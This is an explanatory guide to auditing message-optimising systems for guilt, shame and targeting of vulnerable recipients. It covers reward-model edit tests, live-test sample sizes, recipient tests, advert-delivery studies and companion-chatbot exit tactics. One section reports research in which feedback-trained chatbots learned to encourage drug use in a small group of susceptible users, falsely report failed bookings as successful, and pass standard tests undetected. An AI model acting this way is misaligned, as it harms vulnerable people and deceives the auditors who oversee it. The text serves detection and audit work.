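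A larger sample would make the 10.7 more precise but no closer to 8. Another million random sends would likewise give the charity more precise donation rates for its 12 templates, but still only three of the templates would use guilt. Researchers often overlook this. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that tested the effects of texts, all from two leading political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments, 97% used a single text for each condition, and in about two-thirds some other feature of the text could have caused the result.

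Comparing guilt messages only with other messages that have similar embeddings can fail to correct for this statistically. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) explains that the embedding of a guilt message reflects the guilt as well as the subject, so there may be no similar message without guilt. The paper also proves a limit on how many usable matches remain. If a program can detect guilt from the embedding with an error rate of only 1%, then at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 10% of messages have embeddings that leave real doubt, meaning a chance of guilt between 10% and 90%. The rest have few good matches or none.

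Their remedy is to blank out the words that define the tactic before training the model that produces the embeddings. This works best for tactics with a fixed vocabulary. Guilt is harder to remove this way because a message such as "She waited for your gift. It never came" has no guilt word to blank out.

### Editing by hand

In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) had people edit political arguments to test the effect of intellectual humility, such as admitting that one may be wrong. Some participants wrote 343 arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration, about half of them humble. Others edited these arguments to add or remove humility while keeping everything else, including colourful phrases such as "weapons of murder". Another 1,400 people then rated the originals and the edited versions.

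The researchers compared each argument with its edited versions and averaged the differences, so anything the versions shared cancelled out. Humble arguments seemed less aggressive, but also less informative and persuasive.

Raters scored how humble each text was, and the researchers dropped the 5.95% of edited texts whose scores had moved in the wrong direction. An auditor needs a similar check. Labellers should see both versions of a message without knowing which is the original, and the auditor should discard any pair where the edit left the guilt in or clearly changed something else.

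### Editing for a reward model

Editing by hand is slow, and the auditor may have thousands of messages to test. If the organisation has a reward model, a language model can do the editing and the reward model can predict the responses, so no supporter has to receive anything. The simplest version of this edit test has four steps:

1. The auditor collects messages that labellers have marked as guilt.
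2. A language model rewrites each one without guilt, with instructions to keep the facts, length and style.
3. The reward model predicts the response rate for both versions.
4. The auditor averages the differences.

The rewriting is the weak point of this test because language models tend to correct spelling, tidy sentences and change the tone even when told not to. If the reward model gives higher scores to tidy writing, these edits raise the score of the guilt-free version, and the test underestimates how much guilt raised the original message's score.

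A language model may also tidy a message when it removes a tactic. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by having the model rewrite the message twice, first removing the tactic and then putting it back. The auditor compares the two rewrites, which should be equally tidy, and leaves out the original.

Suppose the invented charity has trained a reward model to predict donation rates, and the auditor tests template 7. The original's second paragraph is clumsy. The language model tidies it in the first rewrite and keeps it tidy in the second.

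| Version | Opening lines | Predicted donation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "She waited for your gift. It never came." | 4.6% |
| Guilt removed | "She is still waiting for help. It has not come yet." | 4.3% |
| Guilt restored | "She was waiting for your help. It never came." | 4.8% |

Comparing the original message with the version rewritten to remove guilt, guilt seems to add 4.6 − 4.3 = 0.3 percentage points. If a second rewrite restores the guilt and that version is used instead of the original, guilt adds 4.8 − 4.3 = 0.5 points. The original and restored versions both use guilt, so the 0.2-point difference between them comes from the rewriting. A single message could give these figures by chance, so the auditor averages over many.

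### The estimator and its assumptions

For n messages that contain the tactic, the RATE estimate is

effect = (1/n) × Σ [R(Re(Re(yᵢ, 0), 1)) − R(Re(yᵢ, 0))]

Here yᵢ is a message, Re(yᵢ, 0) is its rewrite without the tactic, Re(yᵢ, 1) is its rewrite with the tactic, and R is the reward model's score. For messages that lack the tactic, the language model adds it and then removes it. The estimates for messages with and without the tactic can differ, because guilt may raise the score of a thank-you note only a little and the score of an emergency appeal a lot. An auditor who wants to know how much guilt adds to the scores of messages that already use it should use the formula above.

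The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average rests on two assumptions:

- **The side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.** The language model must be as likely to tidy a paragraph when it removes guilt as when it adds guilt. This fails if it tends to invent a named child whenever it adds guilt.
- **The side effects add the same amount to the score with or without the tactic.** If tidy writing raises the score of a thank-you note but makes an accusation seem cold, the side effects will not cancel.

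A third rewrite, in which the language model removes the guilt again, gives a partial check. The average score should match that of the first guilt-free versions. Consistently higher or lower scores would mean that the side effects of rewriting are building up.

### What the RATE experiments found

Reber and colleagues created a case in which they already knew the answer by adding typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The errors should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives the opening vowel an effect of zero, whereas comparing the original with the first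 rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

As the researchers added more errors, the estimates from a single rewrite and from a simple comparison of reviews moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. They also tested whether a review's length affected a program that judges only whether the review is positive. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the researchers made long reviews more likely to be positive.

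With several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, but this is still disputed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length persisted, along with flattery and overconfidence. An auditor should therefore measure the effect of length in the organisation's own reward model.

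None of the RATE experiments tested guilt or shame, so an auditor should first run a version of the vowel test by adding typing errors to the guilt messages only and checking that the estimate for guilt hardly changes. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so doing the same for 2,000 reminders of similar length would cost about $5.

Some messages are unsuitable for the test. When the researchers asked for negative versions of neutral questions, they got phrases such as "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". A receipt with guilt added would probably read just as oddly, and the auditor would learn little about real appeals from its score. The language model also sometimes answered a question in the text instead of rewriting it. The auditor should read a sample of the rewrites and adjust the instructions before running the full test.

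### Letting software propose the explanation

RATE tests a tactic that somebody has already named, perhaps after grouping the messages. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model, the explainer, to propose candidates. It compares two chatbot replies to the same prompt, one of which got a higher score from the reward model:

1. The explainer describes something the higher-scoring reply does more of, such as answering the question directly.
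2. Another model finds the words responsible, then adds the feature to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
3. The explanation passes only if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
4. The researchers train the explainer further, using explanations that passed as good examples and ones that failed as bad examples.

Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed in both directions. The rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training, and 19% to 23% for a method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. Even the best explainer's proposals failed more than half the time, so an auditor should treat an untested explanation as a guess.

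From 50 pairs of replies, the method identified six features that one reward model may reward even though they don't really improve a reply. They include padding, overconfident wording, and repeating the user's details or emotional framing to seem thorough and empathetic. That repetition would matter in an audit of a companion chatbot.

Finding the exact words before editing seems to help. A language model that had not done the editing rated the removals at 9.2 out of 10 with this step and 8.4 without it. Edits can still have side effects. In one example, the edit added a question about which kind of wave the user meant, and the score rose from −4.2 to −1.7, but the edit also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, which could account for some of the rise. Testing both additions and removals offers some protection, since a rewriter that improved every text would make the removals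 fail. Unlike RATE, it does not measure the size of the side effect.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a method for putting a model's conclusions about a person's preferences into plain language that the person can correct. A language model lists reasons for choosing one option over another and condenses them into 10 or 15 named scales, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films. The method then finds the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to each scale.

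In experiments with 450 and 449 people, the named scales predicted choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people delete conclusions they disagreed with added 4.5 points for the dilemmas but did not improve predictions for films, although people in the film experiment preferred the summaries that took account of their deletions. A charity's managers may likewise agree that "our supporters respond to gratitude" even if this predicts nothing. For chatbot replies, the scales captured only about 6% of the variation in the embeddings.

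### Sending both versions to real people

A reward model only predicts how people will respond, and the models at Kuaishou and Meta were often wrong. The charity has to send supporters both versions to learn how they react.

In a live test, a program randomly assigns each supporter to the original or the edited message. The odds have to stay at 50:50 throughout, so the bandit must not choose between the two. Both versions should go out at the same times of day. The auditor should decide in advance which outcome to measure and how many recipients to include, because stopping as soon as the result looks convincing makes false findings more likely.

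The number of people needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For donation rates of 4.0% without guilt and 4.6% with it:

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0439) / 0.006² ≈ 17,900

The charity therefore needs about 35,800 supporters in all. For a 90% chance of detection, it would need about 24,000 for each version.

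A smaller gap takes far more people to detect. The edit test gave two estimates of how much guilt raised the response rate, 0.5 and 0.3 points. Detecting a rise from 4.1% to 4.6% would take about 26,100 supporters for each version, and detecting a rise from 4.3% to 4.6% would take about 74,100. An auditor who planned the live test around the 0.3-point estimate, which came from a single rewrite, would involve nearly three times as many people as necessary.

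Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, point out that a language model's edits are rarely "surgical", so random assignment alone does not isolate the tactic. They adjust for the leftover differences using embeddings with information about the tactic removed. Neubrander and colleagues object that removing all that information can also discard differences the analysis needs. With only three guilt templates, the charity can avoid this dispute by having a person change only the lines that express guilt. If a language model does the editing, the fairer comparison is between the guilt-free version and the one with guilt restored.

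Testing one pair of messages would show only how guilt works in that message. Guilt might work well beside a photograph of a child but badly beside a budget report. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts for each condition. The charity could write 20 pairs and send each version to about 900 people, which would keep the total about the same. It would need more people only if the effect of guilt varied a lot between pairs.

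### Whether to send a shame message as a test

A live test can mean sending people a message the auditor suspects will shame them. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on what they would have received otherwise. The charity already sends 610,000 guilt reminders a month, so replacing 17,900 of them with gentler versions spares some people a guilt reminder.

Writing a new shame message and sending it to 17,900 people who would otherwise have received a thank-you note is much harder to defend. If it raised the donation rate from 4.0% to 4.6%, about 107 more people would give, but all 17,900 would have been exposed to it. Some might complain, as many recipients of the Neighbors letter did in Michigan. The auditor should therefore remove tactics from messages the organisation already sends, and test new shame messages only on a reward model or on volunteers who have agreed to read them.

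Even a test that removes a tactic needs limits. Someone outside the organisation should review the plan, and the auditor should decide beforehand how many complaints would end the test. The test should exclude people who have told the charity about a recent death. Some tactics need no test, such as saying "only until midnight" about an offer that runs all month, because the claim is false however many people respond.

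Using existing random traffic exposes nobody to anything extra. That traffic alone can compare only whole templates, but the charity could add copies of templates 4, 7 and 11 with the guilt removed to the random draw. Each of the 15 templates would then get about 3,330 random sends a month, or 10,000 for the three originals and 10,000 for their copies. The charity would reach 17,900 of each version in less than two months, and the share of random messages that use guilt would fall from 25% to 20%. Some supporters would receive both versions, so the auditor should count only the first one each person gets and run the test longer to replace the excluded messages.

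Paid volunteers, like those in the humility experiment, can consent beforehand and learn the purpose afterwards. Their answers are weaker evidence because they say how persuasive a message seems and do not have to spend any money.

### When the tactic pays

The edit test and the live test can give different results. If the reward model predicts that guilt will increase donations but a large live test shows no increase, the reward model has probably learned a false connection from past messages. The audit report should include this finding, because a language model trained on those predictions would still learn to write guilt messages.

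A live test that finds no difference does not show that the charity did nothing wrong, either. With 17,900 people receiving each version, the test has a one in five chance of missing a real difference of 0.6 percentage points. Even if the bandit selected template 7 because of its photograph, supporters still received the accusation in that template.

Suppose the live test does find response rates of 4.6% with guilt and 4.0% without. Guilt then raises the response rate, at least in these messages and with these supporters, and a policy that learns from donations will tend to send more of it. That doesn't yet prove harm. If a pharmacy removed the frightening fact from "Some inhalers from your batch release no medicine", fewer patients would also respond, and some would keep using an inhaler that doesn't work. To show that guilt harmed the charity's supporters, the auditor needs evidence of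 what happened to them after they read the message.

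## Testing whether vulnerable recipients are treated differently

A live test gives one average for everyone who took part. If guilt raises the invented charity's donation rate from 4.0% to 4.6%, every supporter may have become slightly more likely to give. But the average would also rise by 0.6 percentage points if guilt had no effect on 98% of supporters and raised the donation rate of the other 2% by 30 percentage points (2% of 30 is 0.6). Software that uses facts about its recipients can learn to pick out that 2%.

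Overall rates can also hide differences in treatment. Suppose one message policy uses guilt in 12% of its reminders to each supporter. Another uses it in 95% of reminders to 2% of supporters and 10% of reminders to everyone else. The second policy's overall rate is 11.7%, almost the same as the first's, but it puts nearly constant pressure on a few people. A response-rate objective favours the second policy if most people ignore guilt and a few give in to it.

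### Changing one fact about the recipient

An auditor can look for such a policy with a *recipient test*, which keeps the situation fixed, changes one trait of the recipient and compares the messages:

1. List traits that could make a person easier to pressure, such as old age, debt, loneliness, a recent death in the family or having given in before.
2. Take a few hundred real records, with codes in place of names, and make a copy of each with one trait changed.
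3. Run both versions through a copy of the policy that sends nothing. A bandit should repeat its draw thousands of times for each record, and a language model should write several messages for each.
4. Have labellers apply the codebook without knowing which record produced which message.
5. Compare each tactic's share before and after the change.
6. Repeat the test with a fact that should not matter, such as the supporter's code number, to see how much the results vary by chance.

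The test can settle whether the charity's policy responds to past gifts or to age, which the imitation tree left open. The invented results below point to past gifts:

| Change to the record | Supporters tested | Guilt before | Guilt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code number | All | 61% | 61% |
| Age raised from 45 to 75 | All aged 45 | 60% | 61% |
| Last gift moved from 3 to 18 months ago | Current donors who never gave after template 7 | 36% | 82% |
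| A past donation after template 7 added | Former donors without one | 82% | 92% |

Older supporters may still receive more guilt-inducing messages than younger ones, because more of them have stopped giving. The auditor should therefore also use the send log to compare how often each age group receives these messages. The recipient test only shows which facts about a recipient affect the policy's choice of message.

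A difference in how the policy treats two records isn't always a fault. If adding a note about debt makes the charity's messages gentler, the policy is treating that supporter better. The changed records also need to be plausible, because the policy may respond erratically to records unlike any in its training data, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of past gifts. Some effects appear only when two traits are combined, so the auditor should test likely combinations, such as living alone and having recently lost a partner.

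### Traits the system never sees

The charity's database has no field for loneliness, so an auditor can't test its effect by changing it in a record. But the software may have data showing that someone opens emails at three in the morning and replies within minutes. Late-night use can then act as a *proxy* (a fact that stands in for another because the two tend to occur together) for loneliness. The software can learn to send guilt-inducing messages to people who are awake at night without having any information about why they are awake.

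Removing a sensitive trait from the data offers little protection. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested a Facebook tool that finds people who resemble those on an advertiser's list. After a legal settlement, Facebook had made a second version, for housing, credit and job adverts, which ignored age, gender and postcode, among other things. The researchers gave both versions a list containing only men. The people who saw the advert were over 99% male with the original tool and over 95% male with the restricted one. Lists drawn from a single age group gave similar results.

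An auditor can test for proxies by changing the suspicious behaviour in the record, for example by moving every late-night visit to the afternoon. This works only for proxies somebody has thought of, but a survey can catch others. The charity could ask 1,000 supporters about loneliness and debt, with their consent to match the answers to the log, and compare the messages each group received. Those answers must never reach the message policy, or the audit would give it a better way to find vulnerable people.

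Guessing who is vulnerable is less reliable. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that errors in guessing people's race can hide a real difference in who receives an advert. Guesses about loneliness have the same problem. Suppose 50% of the reminders sent to lonely supporters use guilt, compared with 10% of those sent to others. If only 60% of the people an auditor classes as lonely really are, and 5% of the people classed as not lonely are too, the auditor will find guilt in 34% of the first group's reminders and 12% of the second's. The measured gap will be 22 percentage points instead of 40, and in a small sample it could be indistinguishable from chance.

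### Chatbots that learned to single out 2% of users

The most direct evidence that training on approval can produce this kind of targeting comes from a simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs up in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the chatbot learned |
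|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, and wants to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, which made the user more likely to do it |
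| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model with safety training. Each round of training had the same steps:

1. The chatbot replied to people in situations that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written. There were about 128,000 of these in all.
2. A language model played each user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one.
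3. In action advice, a model also estimated how likely the user was to do the harmful thing. A user who did it had a good experience, which could raise later ratings.
4. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having earned a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as having earned a thumbs down.
5. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

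The original model had behaved well almost everywhere, except in some action-advice conversations, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This was least realistic for therapy conversations, since many people would object if a therapist encouraged their addiction. The researchers therefore split the simulated therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged their habit, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice, and their profiles described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

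The researchers also ran a form of recipient test on a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users. They wrote two profiles of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The profiles differed only in the man's character traits. When they described him as relying heavily on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take a small dose to get through the week. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it praised him for staying clean and questioned his belief that he needed the drug. Yet when the researchers asked the chatbot whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no, so an auditor who relied on such questions would have cleared it.

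The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In one version, half of the users were gameable and the only clue was their favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster than it had with the original profiles. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. An auditor who tested only obvious signs of vulnerability would miss a policy that had learned to select users by an unrelated trait such as favourite colour.

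In another version, both groups began with identical messages and no profiles, so the chatbot could tell them apart only through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Testing whether a chatbot treats vulnerable people differently therefore requires conversations of several turns, with simulated users who react differently to pressure.

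### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained chatbots public tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and for toxic language. One sycophancy test checked whether the chatbots changed their answers to 1,070 quiz questions when the user suggested a right or wrong answer. Another checked whether they gave kinder feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when the user claimed to like them or to have written them. To test for toxic language, the researchers had the chatbots complete each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times.

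Even when all users had been gameable in training, the scores often didn't change. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model, probably because the tests include nobody like the users it had learned to target. A quiz question gives no sign that the person asking it depends on a chatbot for advice.

Asking another language model to judge replies to users like those in training worked better for therapy talk and political questions, where the harm was obvious, than for the other two settings, where the steering was subtler. An outside auditor may not know what those users were like, which is a good reason to request examples of the training data, including user profiles.

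The researchers acknowledge that their simulation is unrealistic in parts, because real booking tools do not fail every time and harmful actions do not reliably lead to better ratings. They ran no tests with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that their simulated feedback is plausible for a minority of users, and that even a small minority is enough for targeting to arise. Their experiments therefore show that training on approval can produce targeting, but do not estimate how many deployed chatbots target vulnerable users.

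Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That is reason to investigate those platforms, but it doesn't establish that the training caused the harm. Attempts to train the behaviour away in the simulation had mixed results, so auditors need to be able to detect it.

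### How many messages to read

Suppose a policy targets 2% of users and half of the messages it sends them are harmful. If everyone receives the same number of messages, 1% of all messages are harmful. The chance that a random sample of n messages contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 messages. Sampling from a group that contains more of the targeted people reduces the number sharply:

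| Where the messages come from | Share that is harmful | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1% | 299 |
| A group in which one in five people is a target | 10% | 29 |
| Targeted people only | 50% | 5 |

The auditor will rarely know in advance which group to check, but even a rough guess about who is vulnerable can save a good deal of work. With 20 suspected groups, reading five messages from each takes only 100 messages. If one group consists entirely of targeted people, the auditor will probably find a harmful message among its five.

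Sampling by group also makes the result easier to interpret. A random sample of 299 messages would contain about three harmful ones, which the company could dismiss as accidents. If 25 of 50 messages to dependent users are harmful, but none of 50 messages to independent users are, chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

The 299 messages should go to 299 different people. If an auditor instead picks 30 users at random and reads about ten messages from each, there is a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that none of the 30 is a target. Reading more messages from those 30 users would not help. Outside auditors who sign up with a few invented identities have the same problem.

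Labelling errors matter more when harmful messages are rare. A labeller who catches 80% of them needs 373 messages instead of 299. False alarms are a bigger problem than missed messages. The language model tested earlier on the charity's reminders wrongly labelled 18 of 240 harmless messages as using guilt. At that rate, in a sample of 299, it would flag about 22 harmless messages and two or three harmful ones, so people would have to check every message it flagged.

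Finding no harmful messages is weak evidence too. A clean sample of 299 messages only makes it unlikely that more than 1% are harmful, so a charity that sends a million reminders a month could still be sending 10,000 harmful ones.

### Adverts that reached people the advertiser had not chosen

Outside researchers have found differences in treatment on real platforms, mostly by studying adverts. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an advert, but the platform decides which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, reversed the recipient test by changing the advert, keeping the eligible audience and other settings the same, and recording who received it on Facebook.

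The adverts reached different audiences even though the researchers had not requested this. Adverts for bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and adverts for cosmetics one that was over 90% female. In the most extreme cases among job adverts, those for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers one that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs one that was 75% Black.

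Researchers also made "male" and "female" advert pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square, although software could still read the images. Facebook delivered the two versions to different audiences. Viewers could not have caused this by reacting to the pictures, so the platform's automatic classification probably did. Budget also affected who saw an advert, because other advertisers compete more for some users. The same advert reached an audience that was over 55% male with a very low budget and under 45% male with a high one. An auditor should therefore give both adverts the same budget and run them at the same time.

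Later audits have found similar differences. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites work showing that adverts for predatory colleges were more likely to reach Black users than white ones. It also found that, in some contexts, adverts from a real campaign promoting resources for small business owners went disproportionately to users Google had classified as male.

These experiments show unequal delivery, but most of the adverts were harmless. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) examined exposure to worse ones. The researchers collected the adverts that 132 US users saw on their computers over three months, and labelled 32,587 of them. Their "problematic" category included scams, clickbait, products Facebook bans, and sensitive subjects such as gambling and weight loss. These made up 12% of the average participant's adverts, but some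 participants saw far more than others. Only 36 people accounted for 80% of all views of deceptive adverts, compared with 60 people for neutral adverts.

To separate the platform's choices from the advertisers', the researchers looked at adverts open to all US adults. The share of these adverts that were problematic was 7.7 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones (95% interval 2 to 13). Clickbait accounted for 4.1 points of the difference. The share of deceptive adverts was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants, but this difference did not appear when the researchers included adverts with narrower targeting.

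Ali and colleagues conclude that Facebook's delivery system was at least partly responsible. Their evidence is less conclusive than an experiment would provide, because they did not know the advertisers' budgets or everything the participants had done on Facebook. They also did not study whether people with gambling addictions saw more gambling adverts, the kind of targeting an auditor would most want to know about.

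The unit of measurement can also hide a difference. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta changed how it delivers housing adverts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the settlement measures how often people see an advert, not how many different people see it. The charity's auditor should count both messages and recipients, because 1,000 guilt messages could mean one each for 1,000 supporters or 50 each for 20.

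### Gamblers, scam victims and distressed teenagers

Court cases and leaked documents describe people an auditor would class as vulnerable, but they rarely prove that optimisation singled them out. In one of the best-known cases, a British problem gambler, known in court as RTM, sued Sky Betting and Gaming. The Guardian reported that he received more than 1,300 marketing emails, and Insurance Journal's *Sky Betting Illegally Collected Gambler’s Data, Court Rules* (2025) put his losses at more than £45,000 over almost ten years. According to SCL's *High Court rules on targeting advertising to “recovering online gambling addict”*, he claimed that the company used profiling algorithms and personalised marketing that fed his compulsion.

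RTM won in the High Court in January 2025, but the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in April 2026 and sent the case back, according to the summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). The summary accepts that he was a problem gambler, that the company processed his data and sent him targeted marketing, and that he lost money. The courts have not resolved whether the marketing made him gamble more or whether the company broke the law. The appeal judges also held that the High Court had not been entitled to find that the company used cookies to personalise his marketing.

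The main legal question was whether RTM had consented. The Court of Appeal decided that consent depends on what a person communicates and the circumstances required by law, and that a particular customer's vulnerability is irrelevant. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat valid consent to marketing as evidence that the recipient could resist it.

The Reuters investigation reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* page describes internal Meta documents stating that people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because the company personalises adverts according to users' interests. This targets people who have responded before, though the published account does not say how many more scam adverts they see. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view" of the company's approach to fraud. An outside auditor could test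 the claim with matched accounts that differ only in whether they have clicked on a suspicious advert.

In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) made a more serious allegation to the US Senate, that Meta identified when teenagers were emotionally fragile and knowingly sold advertisers the chance to target them. The account deserves attention because Wynn-Williams is a former Facebook executive, but the supporting documents it cites are a patent application and a marketing guide, and neither shows that a particular campaign reached teenagers in this way. If the allegation is true, it describes a deliberate business practice rather than a tactic that emerged from software without anyone intending it.

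Meta's research provides firmer evidence about what distressed teenagers saw, though it concerns Instagram posts, not marketing. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal study of posts that judged or prominently displayed people's bodies, or related to disordered eating. Duan (段) gives the figures in a Chinese summary of the Reuters report. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers in the 2023–24 school year and sampled the posts they saw over three months. Such posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who said Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, compared with 3.3% for the others.

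The study does not show why the two groups saw different posts. The algorithm may have learned what held the attention of unhappy teenagers, or some of them may have searched for such posts themselves. Meta's researchers also cautioned that they had only found a correlation, so the posts may have made the teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already felt bad may have been more drawn to them.

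## Measuring whether the response came at the recipient's expense

In a live test at the invented charity, using guilt might raise donations from 40 to 46 for every 1,000 reminders. The software records a 1 for each of the six extra donors, although they may feel quite differently about their gifts. One had meant to give for months and is glad of the push, while another gave €20 to stop feeling terrible and resents it.

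Economists usually take a person's choice as evidence of what is good for that person. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) point out that this approach is problematic when the act of choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. A supporter who donates after reading "She waited for your gift. It never came" has shown only that giving felt better than refusing. The message made refusing feel worse, so the supporter might have been happier without it. Supporters who feel guilty and still give nothing may also be worse off, and the donation rate doesn't measure that harm.

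An auditor can't tell from the response alone whether the recipient welcomed the push. Each measurement below should compare people who got the guilt message with people who got the same message without the guilt, because some supporters dislike every appeal.

| Measure | How to collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unsubscribes and complaints | Count them for a month after each message | Most people who dislike a message just delete it |
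| Regret | Ask donors a week later whether they are glad they gave | People tend to defend what they have already done |
| Enjoyment | Ask recipients how they felt when the message arrived | A warning about a faulty inhaler is welcome but not enjoyable |
| Stated wants | Ask "Do you want to get messages like this?" | People may describe who they would like to be |
| Price of avoidance | Offer a real choice between money and a gentler message | It is slow, and only volunteers take part |
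| Avoidance after a warning | Announce the message and let people skip it | Busy people skip welcome messages too |

### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, show how far a person's response can differ from what they wanted. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. Users said goodbye before leaving in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones, so the app often gets a clear signal that someone is about to go.

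To see what apps do with that signal, the researchers had a language model play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, the user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers labelled each reply. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, withheld information or a similar tactic to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this, so a companion chatbot can evidently work without such tactics.

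The next experiment tested whether the tactics worked. The researchers asked 1,161 US adults to chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six replies at random, and the person could leave at once or stay for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a single exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

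| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "No, you're not going," while grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
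| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Withholding information had the largest effect. It raised the number of further messages about 16-fold, though from a very low starting point. The average person sent three or four more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

Expected enjoyment did not explain the extra messages under any of the five tactics. After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when the reply arrived, including whether they thought it would be fun to continue. Anger partly explained the extra messages under all five tactics, and curiosity partly explained them when the chatbot withheld information. A repeat with 1,160 people compared only the withholding tactic with a neutral farewell. Average curiosity was about 68 out of 100 with the tactic and 51 without it, while expected enjoyment was about 57 in both groups. The tactic worked as well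 after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the person had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. About 43% of the people answered politely, and one told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too." A system that rewards continued conversation would count all 250 as successes.

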